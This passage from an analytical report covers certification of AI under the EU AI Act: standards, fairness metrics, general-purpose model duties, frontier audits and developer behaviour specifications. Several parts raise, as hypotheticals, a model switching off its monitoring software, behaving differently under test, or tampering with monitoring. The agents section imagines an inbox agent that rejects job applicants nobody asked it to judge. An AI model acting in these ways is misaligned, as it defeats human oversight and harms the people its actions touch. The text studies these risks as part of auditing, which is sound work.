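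The employer would then have to produce technical documents and test results for a model that it cannot inspect. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider has to help by supplying documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing, and authorities can fine it if it refuses. It owes no help, however, if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to the provider, which shouldn't have to support a use it ruled out, but it is bad for the applicants because it leaves testing the chatbot to the employer, the party least able to do it.

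*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that duties pass down the supply chain through compulsory exchanges of information. In the third situation, this exchange may stop at the vendor. Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers about information and access, but it is uncertain whether a vendor that has ruled out high-risk uses could still owe an employer such an agreement. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

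### Products advertised for everything

Most chatbot vendors describe their products more broadly than the company in the first situation did. They offer help with whatever the customer wants, though some exclude hiring or credit decisions in their terms of service. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines covers these products.

If a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose and classify it as high-risk. Under the draft, this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Merely excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing suggest such uses. Freshfields, a law firm, considers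 this particularly important for general-purpose systems. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The paragraph would also change who is responsible in the third situation. Article 25 makes the employer a provider only if the chatbot was not already high-risk. If the vendor had advertised the chatbot for all office work, it would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale. The employer would remain a deployer, and the vendor would be at fault for having no risk analysis, test results or instructions for hiring.

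One argument for this approach is that a provider that offers a product for everything has, on an ordinary reading, offered it for hiring. The Commission is still interpreting the provider's own words, as the EU's Court of Justice did with the advertisements for blank wristbands. Another argument is that having one vendor test a chatbot for hiring is more efficient than having ten thousand employers each test it.

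The part about feasible and foreseeable uses is harder to defend. The Act separates the purpose a provider intends from the misuse it can foresee, but paragraph 12 brings foreseeability into the definition of purpose. Lawmakers included foreseeable results explicitly in 2026, when they banned systems that generate intimate images of people without consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate such images and, separately, systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The second part would hardly have been necessary if an intended purpose already included whatever a provider could foresee.

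A vendor whose chatbot counted as high-risk for every purpose would also face a practical difficulty in choosing suitable metrics for hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and dozens of other uses, because it knows nothing about some of them. Most vendors would surely exclude these uses in all their materials instead. Any employer that ignored the exclusion would then become responsible, perhaps without a right to the vendor's help. Paragraph 12 calls for consistent descriptions but does not require the chatbot to refuse excluded uses. Building in refusals would still help the vendor's case by making those uses less feasible.

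Article 3(12) defines a system's purpose as the use "intended by the provider", and the 2026 Regulation, in explaining safety functions, also describes purpose as something the provider determines. This rules out a rival reading in which the user sets the purpose, so that a general-purpose chatbot has none until somebody types a request. That reading does describe how people use chatbots rather well, and Article 25 partly reflects it by making the employer responsible for a new purpose.

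The user's reading would also leave nothing to assess before sale. Each employer would have to examine its own use of the chatbot, and most have neither the skill nor the access to do that. But the employer knows things the vendor doesn't, such as which jobs are open and whether a human reads the rejected applications. Neither the vendor nor the employer could supply all the information a certifiable claim needs alone.

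Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines may still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software company Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page of the European Commission's online help service, still called the guidelines a draft in September, and there is no sign that the Commission had adopted a final text by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need good reasons on file.

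### People whom the provider's statement leaves out

Article 9 requires the provider to consider risks to everyone's fundamental rights, including people who never use the system, but the provider does this before it knows who the deployers will be. A company that sells a tool for screening applicants for hospital jobs may have tested it on CVs from nurses who trained locally and had no career breaks, while a hospital that recruits abroad will receive very different CVs.

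Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use an Annex III system. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and list the categories of people likely to be affected "in the specific context" and the harms they may face. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A public hospital would have to consider nurses with foreign qualifications or long career breaks, even if the vendor had not mentioned them.

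If the clinic's assistant counted as emergency patient triage under Annex III and the clinic provided a public service, Article 27 would require the clinic to identify the patients who wait longer because of false alarms. These patients may never have used the assistant, and a vendor's purpose statement could easily leave them out. Article 27 would not apply if the assistant were high-risk only because it is a medical device.

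The duty to carry out an impact assessment applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private warehouse company that screens applicants with the same tool as a public hospital is exempt. Data-protection law will usually require the company to carry out a similar assessment, and the AI Act gives its applicants the right to know that a high-risk system is involved and to have the system's role in the decision explained. These rights help applicants after they have been rejected, whereas an impact assessment is meant to find problems beforehand.

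The assessment also has no pass mark. The deployer writes it, sends the results to a public authority and may then use the system. The preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups but does not require it. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, and deployers may refer to a data-protection assessment they have already done instead of repeating it. A deployer that copies its earlier answers is unlikely to identify affected people whom the first assessment missed.

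### Agents that receive their tasks while running

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to fill a warehouse vacancy. The agent advertises the job, reads 200 applications, rejects 185 and invites 15 people to interviews. The manager never asked it to screen applicants, but it could hardly have filled the vacancy without doing so.

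This case is still manageable. If the provider advertised the agent for any office task, paragraph 12 would make the agent high-risk from the start. If the provider consistently excluded recruitment, the manager's instruction would give the agent a new purpose, and the employer would probably become its provider under Article 25.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the manager says only "clear my inbox" and the agent rejects job applicants it considers weak. The provider had excluded recruitment, and the manager did not intend it. Article 25 covers a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that modifies the purpose, and an agent that picks its own next step is none of these. One could argue that the employer is responsible because it gave the agent access to the inbox, or that the provider should have foreseen the misuse. But if the agent was not high-risk when it went on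 sale, Article 9 did not require the provider to look for such misuse.

The Act requires the provider to choose test metrics that suit the intended purpose before the system goes on sale. This is difficult for an agent, because its task may not exist until months later, and the agent may pass part of it to another company's agent. The definition of foreseeable misuse refers to interaction with other AI systems, so lawmakers had considered something like this, at least for high-risk systems.

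The official documents contain little about agents so far. The 2026 Regulation's codes for notified bodies list "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies that no other code covers. The general principles in the Commission's draft guidelines do not discuss agents, although a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), lists agentic systems among the subjects that the guidelines clarify.

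A provider could reduce the problem by limiting what the agent does at each step. Before rejecting an applicant, for example, the agent would recognise that it was about to evaluate somebody for a job, stop, and ask a human. A tester could then check whether the agent follows the written exclusion by preparing 300 inboxes that contain job applications and counting how often it evaluates the applicants. If it never does, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident, by the same arithmetic as for the clinic's certificate, that the true rate is below 1 in 100 for inboxes of that kind. Somebody would have to list the steps the agent must not take alone, but would not have to predict every task it might receive.

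### Liability for foreseeable use

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives foreseeable use a larger role. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the specific needs of the group of users it is intended for. A vendor could therefore be liable for a use it never stated, if that use was reasonably foreseeable. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage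 to property and loss of data. The clinic's patient might have a claim if the assistant missed her heart attack, but an applicant whom the chatbot unfairly rejected would not, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own.

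## European standards: who chooses the threshold when groups disagree

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the details to technical standards. This causes little trouble for lifts, because people rarely disagree about how closely a lift should line up with the floor when it stops. Setting a standard is harder for software that helps decide who gets a loan, because a threshold that suits one group of applicants may be bad for another.

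### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

The European Commission begins by sending a request to one or more recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and a revised one in 2025.

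Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in JTC 21. A finished draft normally goes to a public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through the national bodies, and then to a formal vote of the members. The European Commission told an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. It said they advise on what the Act means but do not draft or vote.

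Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider may show compliance another way, though few will want the extra work. The European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If the committee's work is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but it told the ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

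The presumption matters especially for hiring and credit systems, because providers assess these systems themselves. If the standard sets a poor limit, no outside assessor will question it before the system is sold.

### The standards so far

By early December 2026, only one of the standards the Commission requested, EN 18286 on quality management, appears to have reached the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

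EN 18286 covers how a company organises and documents its work. It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which is a large claim for a standard with this scope. A provider could presumably follow it carefully and still sell a credit tool that rejects too many applicants who would have repaid.

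The standards closer to accuracy and fairness are not ready. In July, Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still showed risk management (prEN 18228, where "pr" marks a draft), bias (prEN 18283), datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as under development. There is no sign that any of these had been published by early December. Even the plan for accuracy is unclear. In January, researchers had found the number prEN 18229-2 attached to a draft on accuracy and robustness, but in Luxembourg's list it belongs to a draft on transparency.

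CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards through a decision that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. They can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and would then deal with the enquiry's comments in the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reports that the fast track covers drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that critics think a smaller drafting group weakens consensus. A consumer group that objects to how the draft on bias measures unfairness might therefore have to wait until after publication for an answer.

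The delays have also affected the law. The Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, with a final deadline in each case (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards. The dates now in the Act are fixed, so the rules for credit scoring will apply from December 2027 whether or not the bias standard exists.

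### Four choices behind "appropriate" accuracy

According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a provider has to make four choices before it can call a system accurate enough: what to measure, how to balance several measures, whom to test on and where to set the pass mark. The paper's running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

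The choice of measure depends on which errors matter most. Suppose two apps each check 1,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma. The cautious app misses 1 melanoma and raises 150 false alarms, while the relaxed app misses 4 and raises 30. The relaxed app is more accurate, at 96.6 per cent against 84.9, but accuracy counts a missed cancer the same as an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist.

A provider could instead count each missed melanoma as equal to *w* false alarms. The cautious app then scores *w* + 150 and the relaxed app 4*w* + 30. A lower score is better, so the cautious app does better if *w* is more than 40. The provider cannot find out by testing whether a missed melanoma is worse than 40 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such number is ethically controversial, since it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health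 service.

Providers often combine several measures into a single score, which can hide the choice of threshold. One popular score, F1, is a kind of average of recall (the share of melanomas that the app finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). The relaxed app scores 0.48 and the cautious one 0.20. A hospital that saw only these scores would not know that the app with the better score misses four times as many cancers. Publishing recall and precision separately would reveal this, but someone would still have to set the minimum acceptable level for each.

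The result also depends on who is in the test. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so developers try to give the test data the same mix of people as the full dataset. This is difficult when they have to match sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once. A test with 20 melanomas might include only one from a Black woman, and the app's score for Black women with melanoma would then be either 0 or 100 per cent.

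The pass mark depends on what the software is used for. If a hospital uses it instead of a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologist. If it only helps family doctors decide whom to refer, a lower score may be good enough. The FDA faces the same difficulty in choosing between a panel of experts and a median clinician as the benchmark.

The Act requires providers to justify their metrics in the technical documents, but no existing standard specifies which metric to use or what a justification should contain. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to focus on procedure and leave the four choices to providers, and ultimately to enforcement authorities.

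The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes this outcome rather likely. It calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. A standard could meet both conditions by defining exactly how to count missed melanomas, without limiting how many are acceptable.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across so many high-risk uses. That must be true of a standard that covers both detecting skin cancer and screening job applications. A standard for one type of product could set a threshold, much as a Common Criteria protection profile sets requirements for smartcards. However, the narrower documents on accuracy that JTC 21 is preparing cover technologies (computer vision and language processing) rather than uses.

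### A fairness calculation with two groups

Suppose the bank buys software that flags loan applicants likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. The vendor tests it on 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants, of whom 500 of the younger and 200 of the older would default. In both groups the software flags 80 per cent of the people who would default, and 80 per cent of its flags are right. The vendor announces that the software treats the two groups equally.

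The software flags 80 per cent of the 500 younger defaulters, which is 400 people. Those 400 make up 80 per cent of its flags in that group, so it flags 500 younger applicants in total, 100 of them wrongly. Among the older applicants, it flags 160 of the 200 defaulters. Those 160 make up 80 per cent of its 200 flags in that group, so the other 40 are wrong.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
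|---|---|---|
| Would default and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would default but not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay and not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Defaulters flagged (true positive rate) | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Flags that are right (precision) | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Repayers flagged (false positive rate) | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

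A younger applicant who would have repaid is therefore four times as likely to be refused as an older applicant who would have. The vendor's two figures and the younger applicant's complaint are both correct.

The gap is not peculiar to these numbers. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, then

false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

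When the first two measures are equal across groups, only *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) can differ. Its value is 1 for the younger applicants and 0.25 for the older ones, which gives the ratio of four to one. All three measures can match only if the groups default at the same rate or the software makes no false accusations. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, credits Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. with showing that some fairness measures are mathematically incompatible in this way.

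Making one measure equal across the groups makes another unequal. If the vendor improves the software for younger applicants, so that it still catches 400 defaulters but wrongly flags only 25 people, the false positive rate becomes 5 per cent in both groups. Older applicants can then complain that a flag on them is wrong 1 time in 5, compared with 1 time in 17 for younger applicants.

A vendor that can choose its fairness measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes its system look fair. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". EU law has no formula that would prevent this, because the law prohibits discrimination rather than unfairness in general. A seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages people of a certain age can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means, and courts must judge this case by case.

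A certificate that only called the software "fair" would therefore be too vague. To be specific, it would have to name the measure and the groups, for example that the software flags the same share of defaulters among younger and older applicants, to within two percentage points. It should also explain how the defaulters were counted. The bank never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so the 500 and the 200 would be partly guesses.

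### Letting the committee decide

JTC 21 could choose the measure for everyone. If the standard required equal false positive rates for credit tools, a vendor couldn't switch to precision after a bad result, and banks could compare products on the same measure. Small companies would not have to work out their own theory of fairness. The choice would be public and open to comment before anyone relied on it.

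The objection is that statistical expertise does not give anyone the authority to decide how much wrongly refusing a loan matters compared with making a bad one. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) press this point in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, arguing that standard-setting is a technical discussion that tends to exclude the public and other non-experts.

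The committee's membership is in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, brought the complaint that led to the ombudsman's inquiry. It claims that industry dominates JTC 21 and that large technology firms have too many seats. In response, the European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

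That figure is hard to rely on. The Commission gives no response rate, admits it has no official statistics, and cites results on a platform that requires a login. "Independents" might include consultants with clients in the industry, which is why the Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to write the text. The membership list doesn't help either, because it gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

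There is better evidence that civil society takes part. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to the quality management standard from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. A small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The environmental body ECOS mostly observes. Equinet, which represents equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights are also active.

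The EU pays for much of this work. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions €366,000, but that money has to cover all their standards work, not only AI. Long procedures and a shortage of specialists still make it hard for these groups to take part.

The Observatory also asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including publishing members' affiliations. The Commission replied that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair reason to let those companies take part, but not to hide which members work for them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026 the ombudsman called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance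 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Even a perfectly balanced committee might decline to choose a threshold. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt examined the past work of one major standards body and found that it usually followed existing consensus, but there is no consensus on the threshold for the bank's software. The Commission cannot easily fill this gap when it reviews the standard, because it checks the text against the Act, which requires only "appropriate" accuracy.

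### Disclosure by default

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards require disclosure and leave hard ethical decisions to people who are closer to the system's use and have the legitimacy to make them. A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. They also want this approach to limit the provider's freedom to make those ethical decisions alone.

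For the bank's software, the standard could require the vendor to report the first four rows of the table for each group. Every disputed measure can be calculated from those eight numbers, so the vendor could no longer hide an awkward result by choosing another measure. A bank, a regulator and a consumer group could each apply its own criterion to the same numbers. Similarly, Britain's rival halal certifiers have been advised to put the method of slaughter on the label.

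Disclosure also suits a standards committee's strengths, because its engineers and statisticians can agree on how to count wrongful refusals even if they would never agree on how many are acceptable.

Even with public reporting, the vendor chooses the point at which the software flags an applicant, or lets the bank choose it, and neither is harmed by a wrongful refusal as the applicant is. If the vendor reports a false positive rate of 20 per cent and the bank accepts it, disclosure has changed nothing for the younger applicants. Public reporting would still be a real addition, because under the Act as it stands most of this information goes to authorities and deployers.

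An authority could use the figures to impose a limit. It would have more legitimacy than the vendor, and it could set different limits for mortgages and small overdrafts. However, it would be acting after the software was on sale, and authorities in different countries might choose different limits. Disclosure works best when the people who receive the figures can refuse the product, and a large bank can do that much more easily than its customers can.

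### Approval by the people affected

The people affected could decide for themselves. Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, propose that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. The operator would first write an alignment statement describing the system's purpose, data, risks and benefits, whom it is likely to affect, and how the operator tried to align it. The people affected would then sign an approval statement that records how long the approval lasts and what happens if the system behaves differently. The operator would pay them for the effort of understanding this information.

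Hodel and Kotut give the example of a teacher who wants a language model to write quizzes and mark essays. School administrators and parents, acting on behalf of the students, approve it for a year. They can attach conditions, such as requiring that the model not sound like a person. If the parents later discover that a statement about the model's environmental impact was false, the teacher stops using the model and can complain to its provider. Parents who object to the model's values could ask the school to add a second model from another company.

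The argument for the proposal is strong. If the operator needs people's consent, it is harder for a provider to overlook them in its statement of purpose or for a committee to outvote them. The approval would also be specific and dated, like a narrow certificate.

Universal explicit approval works far better for a class of thirty than for a bank. Hodel and Kotut themselves call it "practically infeasible" and offer it as an ideal for rethinking regulation rather than a finished scheme. They suggest scoring systems by the share of affected people who approve. At the bank, a majority of older applicants could give the software a high score while younger applicants were still refused loans. People who expect to default would have a reason to reject any software that worked. Someone who urgently needs a loan is in a poor position to withhold approval.

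Hodel and Kotut's complaint mechanism looks more practical, because only people with a grievance have to act. People could complain if a system affected them without their approval, or in a way they had not approved. The operator could then change the system, use it on fewer people, or add alternatives. Hodel and Kotut would not accept a complaint based only on political or aesthetic disagreement, but they would accept one about systematic disregard for a minority's dialect. An official would therefore need a criterion for deciding which complaints are justified.

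The AI Act already lets people complain to an authority if they think a system breaks the Act's rules. A younger applicant could use this right against the bank's software once the high-risk rules apply. She would have to argue that wrongly refusing 20 per cent of the people in her position is not an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the authority would have no agreed figure to judge her complaint against.

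## General-purpose models: auditing a system with no single purpose

The vendor of the bank's credit software knows that banks will use it to assess loan applicants. The developer of the language model inside the clinic's assistant knows much less about how the model will be used, because the next customer might build a triage tool, a maths tutor or a murder-mystery game. The EU AI Act calls such a system a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products.

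A certifier can't certify a general-purpose model for a particular use when the developer finishes it, because most of the details that a certifiable claim needs don't exist yet. For example, to count the emergencies a model misses at a clinic, a tester needs the clinic's list of warning signs, its instructions to the model, and a nurse. The developer could test the model in an invented clinic, but the result would only describe how the model performs there.

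The Act therefore treats the model separately from the products that contain it. A model becomes part of an AI system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The high-risk rules apply to the system, and the model's provider has separate duties that don't include a conformity assessment or a CE mark.

### Duties without a stated use

Article 53 applies to almost every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The information for companies that build on the model matters most to the clinic. The vendor might learn from it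 that the model is weaker in Polish than in English, but not how often the assistant misses emergencies, because the model's provider has never seen the assistant.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread at scale through the products built on a model. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human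 control.

Some of these risks depend less on the setting than the clinic's criterion did. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a banking app or a tutoring app. But the focus on systemic risk leaves out most of what the clinic cares about. One missed heart attack is hardly a systemic risk, though routinely reassuring people with chest pain might be if the same model answers millions of them.

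These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not issue certificates to providers that satisfy it.

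### What outside evaluators may have to establish

Article 55 does not require a third party to approve the model, but the Code of Practice expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a discussion of who should qualify, held on 15 July 2026 between the Commission's AI Office and experts from 19 organisations. The Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know both the relevant risk area and how to test models, and the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. This resembles accreditation, although the Office says the report reflects its current views, which may change.

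A provider might ask such an evaluator whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or whether it would try to switch off the software that monitors it. The first question is about a capability. One success proves that the model has it, but repeated failures may only mean that the evaluator asked badly. The second question is about a tendency, which also depends on the situation the evaluator sets up, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

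The clinic could not learn from either answer whether the assistant is aligned with its patients. The evaluator's findings could still help the clinic, because a model that switches off monitoring would be a bad basis for any assistant.

### The frontier-auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, would have auditors test a model and also examine the whole company that built it, including its other models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

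The proposal calls for this breadth because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the company as a whole, which it calls an abstraction error. A company might show auditors its public chatbot while its own staff use a version with fewer safeguards. It might change the chatbot's instructions or filters after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run it without any safeguards.

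The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more access and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
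| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; interviews with staff | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
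| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Like the evaluation assurance levels in the Common Criteria, these levels measure confidence in a finding, so an auditor could in principle reach AAL-4 confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for developers of the most capable models generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading few. In January it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027, and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested heavily.

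Each report would state the risks it covers, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and anything the auditors left out and why, so that readers could tell whether the company had refused access or the material was irrelevant. Outsiders would usually get a summary or a redacted version. The report would also name the conditions on which its conclusions depend, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certification would be flagged or downgraded pending review. Auditors might review the company's governance once a year, examine each new release, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically and continuously.

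This handles changing software much better than the Common Criteria did. It still needs a definition of a material change, and *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that nobody has agreed on one. If every change to a filter suspended the certificate, it would hardly ever be valid. If only a new model suspended it, the clinic could be relying on a certificate for safeguards that the company had since weakened.

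The audited company would normally pay for audits at the lower levels, which creates the same conflict of interest that Common Criteria laboratories have. Under the proposal, lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and at AAL-3 someone else would have to pay. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or certify products, and might gain from more auditing, although they are open about how auditing went wrong in other industries.

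### Whether such an audit certifies alignment

In the proposed audit, auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit comes closest to alignment where it covers unintended behaviour, which includes harm to users or third parties because a system pursues the wrong goal.

However, none of the sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a model as aligned. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report repeating the company's capability tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. These conclusions are mostly about the system's capabilities and what the company did.

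Suppose a developer announces that its model never disabled a monitoring program in 10,000 trials. An auditor with access to the logs can check that all 10,000 took place, that nobody left out a bad batch, and that the tested model is the one on sale. This is very useful to anyone who would otherwise have to trust the developer, but it shows only that the announcement is true. If the developer had announced instead that it takes safety seriously, the auditor could easily verify that and learn almost nothing.

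So the proposal mainly certifies that a company's claims are true and its practices are good. It could certify more with better criteria for behaviour, but *Frontier AI Auditing* says that no accepted, sufficiently detailed set exists. The paper also accepts that auditing a developer must be combined with assessments of particular uses, so the clinic would still need its own assessment, with its physicians and their 300 messages.

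### Three behaviour specifications

Some developers have published quite detailed behaviour specifications, which are documents that describe how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its MAI models in September 2026. An auditor could use any of them as a list of criteria.

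OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all put their own rules first, business customers second and users third. (OpenAI calls customers who build products on its models developers, while Microsoft and Anthropic call them operators.) In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a report on the 29 October version, OpenAI says it sets the boundaries, business customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Hennis (2026) points out to future operators that Microsoft ranks its code first, their policies second and users' preferences third. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but this order is not strict. Operators can restrict what the model does for users, but may not turn it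 against users' basic interests.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules no customer can change | Hard safety boundaries, such as refusing to help make a bomb | A few absolute prohibitions, such as serious help with weapons of mass destruction; basic protections for users | The code itself, including bans on help with such weapons and on offensive cyber operations |
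| Oversight and shutdown | The model must not get round monitoring, correction or shutdown | The model may object, but must not undermine correction or shutdown | The model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown |
| Use in training | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

All three documents would generally let the bank tell its sales agent to discuss only the bank's own products. When the customer who will run out of money before Friday asks about an advance on his wages, Anthropic's constitution at least requires the model to tell him it can't help with that, so he can ask elsewhere. An auditor could test this with a few hundred invented customers. Under Microsoft's draft, the ranking alone would give a model no reason to put the customer's question ahead of the bank's policy.

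People who never use the product can't give the model instructions and have no place in the order of authority, so they depend on the model to take them into account. OpenAI's October version includes care for the people a model's actions affect, according to Newsroom America, so the model should take account of patients kept waiting by a false alarm.

Microsoft's draft is the least ready of the three for use in an audit. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft plans a revised version to guide the models it develops from 2027. Hennis adds that the code applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. The code would cover the MAI model in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, but not Copilot as a whole. A certificate stating that Copilot follows the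 code could therefore be false even if its MAI model behaved perfectly.

### Testing models against their specifications

OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Outside researchers have tried to measure how far the models depart from it.

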